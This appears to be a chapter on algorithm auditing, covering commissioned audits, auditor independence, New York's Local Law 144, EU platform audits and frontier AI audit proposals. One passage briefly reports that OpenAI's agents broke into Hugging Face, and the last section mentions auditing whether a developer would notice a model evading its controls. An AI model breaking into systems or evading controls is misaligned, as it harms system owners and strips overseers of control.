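A commissioned audit can also criticize a company harshly and still change little. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. Laura Murphy, a former ACLU official, led it. The final report, published in July 2020, called Facebook's decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump one of several "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, the company's chief operating officer, replied that Facebook would adopt more of the proposals but not all of them, and no one could require it to adopt the rest.

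Most commissioned audits never become public enough for outsiders to debate them. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini identified 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved algorithm audits, and received 152 replies to a survey. When they asked 43 auditors for a link to their methods, seven linked to any documentation and four to results. Several said confidentiality agreements with clients prevented them from sharing these. Yet 82% of those surveyed thought the law should require at least some disclosure of results.

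The survey suggests that auditors have little power over what happens after an audit. Four-fifths had recommended changes that the system's owner did not make, and 65% lacked a commitment from the owner to fix problems within a set time. Being hired did not guarantee access, as 58% of second-party auditors lacked data or technical access they needed, compared with 50% of third-party auditors. Those two percentages are rough because only 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors took part.

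### What a commissioned audit can do better

All the first-party auditors in the survey had access. They can also find a fault before anyone is harmed, whereas an outsider usually has to wait until a product is on sale. In 2018 the press reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

Some contractors also get deep access. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove had gone to court over their plan to test hiring sites with invented job seekers. They later worked with colleagues on a paid audit of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates. This time they could read the source code, check that it applied the four-fifths rule correctly, and run the software on deliberately biased data. Wilson and colleagues (2021) call this a "cooperative audit" and offer it as a model for other companies willing to be audited.

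In an open letter, other researchers objected that pymetrics was advertising a "third-party audit" that it had paid for and that its own employees had helped write up. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, add that the company helped frame the questions. The auditors say they did not tell pymetrics their specific questions or methods in advance. They also published their contract and budget, and kept the right to publish the results whatever they found. HireVue's audit had no comparable public record of its terms, so outsiders could not check Zuloaga's account of who had chosen the scope.

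### Would a different paymaster help?

If auditors go easy on the companies that pay them, the obvious remedy is for someone else to pay. Raji and colleagues looked for evidence in industries with a longer history of audits. Car owners who can choose their own inspector choose lenient ones. Emissions testing stations that can sell other services to the driver pass more cars that should fail. Familiarity matters too. An analysis of nearly 17,000 factory audits found that auditors were more lenient at factories they had inspected before.

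Replacing auditors regularly is only a partial answer, because a new auditor lacks the previous one's knowledge of how the company works. The evidence on compulsory rotation is mixed. Raji and colleagues instead favour having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund, with an oversight board to discipline bad ones.

The best evidence for this comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where high-polluting plants must submit a yearly pollution audit and normally choose and pay the auditor themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. The regulator assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central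 pool. Independent technicians made surprise visits to repeat a sample of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to file a false pass. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest people. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings, and the dirtiest plants cut their emissions the most.

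The experiment cannot show how much of this came from changing who paid the auditors, because it introduced randomly assigned auditors, central payment, repeat measurements and bonuses together. Duflo and colleagues have only non-experimental evidence that the bonuses helped on their own. The lesson may also transfer poorly to algorithms. A second technician can measure the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, and Gujarat's regulator punished plants that were far over it. An auditor of hiring software often has no such limit to apply, and there may be no regulator to act on the result.

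### Would a standard help?

A written standard would make it harder for a company to choose a flattering test only if the standard demanded enough. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied a national standard for testing software that American crime laboratories use to analyze DNA samples. The software estimates how strongly a sample, often a mixture of several people's DNA, points to a suspect. Each laboratory has to test the software before using it in criminal cases, and the standard has set requirements for those tests since 2020.

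Jin and colleagues examined five laboratory reports and found that all of them could be read as meeting the standard while falling short of its aims. For example, an analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong number can distort the result. In one report, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. Two other laboratories gave the software the true number, which an analyst in a real case does not know. The standard is also meant to get laboratories to limit the kinds of sample they use the software on, but none of the five reports set such limits. Jin and colleagues blame vague wording, such as requirements to "address" or "consider" an issue, which a laboratory can satisfy with little or no testing.

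This does not show that the standard made testing worse. Three of the reports predate it, and only one claims to comply with it. Jin and colleagues also read unclear wording as permissively as possible, which a real assessor might not do. All five reports concern the same program, and perhaps a hundred such reports exist. Still, the loopholes matter because at least one federal court has counted compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the software's results as evidence.

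The developers of the most capable AI models face few binding audit standards. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts check these companies' safety and security claims. The auditors would use confidential information and examine the whole organisation as well as its models. Each audit would carry one of four assurance levels, so that readers know how much the auditor took on trust. The first level matches the best current practice. The second requires more confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

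Labelling audits in this way would have made it harder to present a narrow one like HireVue's as a general endorsement. The proposal also includes public disclosure of financial ties, a body to oversee the auditors, and standard contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a friendly auditor. It is less definite about payment, and calls for urgent work on alternatives to fees from the audited company. Several of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, and those organisations could gain business or influence if the proposal succeeds.

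A company can still control an audit when it doesn't pay the auditors. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated without payment, but Goyal and colleagues note that they were limited to seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

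### O'Neil goes to court

Through ORCAA, O'Neil now does much of her work for people who can compel a company to hand over its data, including state attorneys general and law firms bringing class actions. ORCAA's private clients, most of whom had come because they feared regulators or lawsuits, disappeared in 2025 after Donald Trump's re-election. Around the same time, a representative of TikTok asked O'Neil for the third time to help defend the company against a claim that it had harmed young women. She refused because she wanted to work for the other side, which could not afford her. So she helped found a nonprofit, the ORCAA Collaborative Expert Assistance Network (OCEAN), which analyses data for lawyers who represent people harmed by algorithms.

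Such lawyers need statistics because it is hard to prove that a biased hiring tool rejected one woman for being a woman. With data on all the applicants, an analyst can show that the tool disadvantages women in general and estimate what the company owes them as a group. The plaintiffs' analyst also works for a client, but the company has a strong incentive to look for mistakes in the analysis.

O'Neil had seen this work before she founded ORCAA, when the attorney general of Illinois hired her for a case against a payday lender. The lender's staff claimed in testimony not to remember how the business ran, so she reconstructed it from the data. Illinois capped interest at about 36% a year, but the lender also made borrowers buy insurance that was almost never used, which brought the true cost to more than 500%. One graph convinced the judge that the lender should repay its customers. O'Neil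 thought every lender should have to publish the same measure each quarter, but nobody kept calculating it after the case was settled. This is one of the few cases she can discuss, because the settlement is public.

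## What happened when laws began to require audits?

New York City's Local Law 144, the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, has revealed little about whether hiring tools discriminate. Few employers published an audit, most of those audits lacked data on some applicants' race or sex, and the city rarely checked them. The European Union has since required broader audits of large online platforms, and Illinois will require audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models.

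### What New York's law requires

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then went through two rounds of rule-making, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023, as CIO Dive reported. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or rank people for a job or promotion. But it applies only where the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer does one of three things:

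- relies on the software's output alone
- gives that output more weight than any other factor
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's opinion.

Two employers can use the same software and have different legal duties. If one ranks candidates by the software's score and the other treats the score as a minor factor, only the first needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself which description fits, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the decision.

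An employer that uses a covered tool has three main duties, which the law firm DLA Piper sets out in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). It must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example because the candidate has a disability. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting.

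The audit must cover race, sex and combinations of the two. It can leave out age, disability and pregnancy, which are also common grounds for discrimination in hiring. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research that attributes these omissions and the definition of a covered tool partly to industry lobbying.

### An audit that nobody can fail

For each group, the auditor reports the selection rate and the impact ratio. Local Law 144 requires employers to disclose these figures but sets no minimum for either, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. Other laws still forbid discrimination, and federal agencies use the four-fifths rule as a guide. In theory, applicants will avoid employers with bad results, and employers will choose fairer tools to avoid losing applicants.

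Gerchick and colleagues illustrate the calculation with 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. The tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule.

Now suppose that another 20 applicants did not state their sex. The auditor has to report how many such people there were, but leaves them out of the calculation. The true ratio depends on who they were and how they fared. If the men's rate stays at 0.5, the possibilities include these:

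| The 20 applicants of unrecorded sex | Women who applied | Women who advanced | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 100 | 40 | 0.80 |
| All women, none advanced | 120 | 40 | 0.67 |
| All women, all advanced | 120 | 60 | 1.00 |
| Half women, none of whom advanced | 110 | 40 | 0.73 |
| Half women, all of whom advanced | 110 | 50 | 0.91 |

So a published ratio of 0.8 could conceal a clear breach of the four-fifths rule or no difference at all.

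For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the law requires the auditor to calculate the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers choose their own cut-offs, which may be much higher. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.33, which the published audit would not show.

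### Why a missing audit proves little

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for audits as a job seeker would. The students checked 391 employers about five months after enforcement began and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book on hiring algorithms, called the law "absolutely toothless" in comments to SHRM, a human resources association.

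But the other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition. Others may have sent their notices by email or posted an audit where the students did not find it. Some may have ignored the law. Outside researchers can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the rest are breaking the law, or how many, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

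Employers also have a reason to withhold a bad result. A low impact ratio on a company's website could help someone sue it for discrimination, which might cost far more than the city's fine. At the top rate, the fine for one violation lasting all year would be $547,500. The published audits may therefore be more favourable than the ones employers withheld.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, spending hundreds of hours over about 18 months. They found 44 reports published by early November 2024, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. These included audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The city keeps no public register, so the researchers had to search careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some companies replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which erased the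 old results. An employer that still uses a tool needs a new audit every year, but the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues found that in 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of ratios were above that level. The two results are compatible because each report contains many ratios. Wright's 13 distinct reports had 386 in total, or about 30 each, so even if only 4% were low, many reports would contain at least one. Some low ratios may also be due to chance, particularly in small groups. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found appeared when the auditor divided applicants by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

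Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor reported that some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and several audits had far more applicants with unknown details than with known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated upper and lower limits for the impact ratios, much as in the table above. When they assumed that all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, which they accept is unlikely, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%. A published ratio of 0.8 or more may therefore prove little, though neither figure is an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

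The data auditors had did not always come from the employer's own applicants. Auditors may pool results from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions. Gerchick and colleagues think it likely that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools. Pooling gives the auditor more data, but employers may set different cut-offs, and discrimination by one employer could fail to show up in the average.

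If there are too few real applicants, the law lets the auditor use "test data", which it defines as anything other than records of the tool's use. About 16% of the reports relied on such data. In some audits, the applicants' scores were random numbers from a standard programming function. Random scores usually give every group a similar result, whatever the real tool does. In another case, the test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

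Companies made broad claims despite these weaknesses. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no bias influenced its candidate screening, but the public version omitted the size of each group and the number of applicants with missing details. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even where it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. This is audit-washing, and the law makes it easier because it defines what an auditor must calculate but not what counts as a good result.

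Two of the six researchers work for the ACLU, which wants stronger rules on hiring algorithms. The team has published its data and code, so others can check the figures.

### Did the city enforce the law?

The agency in charge was poorly prepared for the job. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the City Council in June 2025 that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new money to make up for this. The agency relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and she said it had not received a significant number of them.

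An applicant who suspects bias may not know that the employer uses a tool, or whether the law covers it. Complaining was also difficult. When staff of the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

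The Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, covered the law's first two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. According to DLA Piper, the city had not followed its own review procedure or consulted its technology office.

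These were potential violations, and the Comptroller's staff could not determine whether each company had broken the law. The results for the 32 companies also don't show how many employers ignored the law, because the agency had taken their names from lists of companies that had already published an audit.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better, seek technical advice and monitor whether employers renewed their audits. But it declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found, to study why so few people complained, or to create a process for finding violations without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt still expect stricter enforcement. They write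 for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. DCI sells these audits, so it would benefit if employers took the law more seriously.

Enforcement may become stricter under Samuel Levine, who took over the agency in 2026 after leading consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In his budget testimony of May 2026, Levine described more funding, a larger authorised staff and several cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchises and other businesses. None of the cases he listed was under Local Law 144, though the list may not be complete. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in October he presented a strategy for regulating AI that emphasised enforcing existing laws. The following month, the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies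 to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacted them.

### Europe's audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. Auditors check whether each company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing the risks its service poses to elections, children and fundamental rights, and taking reasonable steps to reduce those risks.

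Article 37 of the Act gives these auditors powers that auditors in New York lack. A platform has to let them see all relevant data and enter its premises, whereas Local Law 144 does not specify any level of access. The auditor must also reach a verdict: positive, positive with comments, or negative. After any verdict other than positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. It can reject a recommendation, but must explain why and say what it will do instead. Platforms must publish the audit reports but may remove confidential information.

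Auditors can reach firmer verdicts when the legal duty is specific. An auditor can easily check whether a platform offers a complaints form, but must use judgement to decide whether it has taken "reasonable" steps against a risk to elections. Vague wording may also let a platform comply with little effort, as with the standard for DNA software.

The platform also chooses its auditor. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result, and for a year before and after the audit, the auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the matters audited. Large accounting firms carried out much of the first round of audits, whose reports appeared in late 2024. These firms have the staff for the work, but they also sell tax advice and consulting to large companies, and the Act allows such business if it is unrelated to the matters audited. This raises the same worry about leniency as with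 emissions testing stations, but it is not evidence that any particular platform audit was lenient.

The Act relies on outside researchers as well as hired auditors. Under Article 40, researchers approved by a national regulator can request a platform's internal data to study the risks it poses to society, and platforms must also give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public. This gives outsiders a legal way to get some of the evidence that earlier auditors obtained by scraping or with false accounts. Platforms can still resist, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

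### From hiring tools to AI developers

Illinois prohibits the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, whereas New York City's law requires employers to measure disparities in hiring. The Illinois prohibition comes from amendments to the state's Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 and also require employers to give notice when they use AI in these decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

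In July 2026 Illinois also enacted SB 315, which requires large developers of the most capable AI models to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028. It is the first American state law to do so, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The subject of the audit has changed along with the companies being audited. Under Local Law 144, an auditor measures how a tool already in use treats applicants of different races and sexes. Under SB 315, the auditor examines a developer's safety practices, which are meant to prevent accidents and misuse that may never have happened before. An auditor of a hiring tool can compare the tool's impact ratio with 0.8, but there is no similar figure for judging whether a developer has protected its model well enough against theft or would notice the model evading its controls. The developer's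 auditor will depend more on internal records and staff interviews, and outsiders will find the audit harder to repeat.
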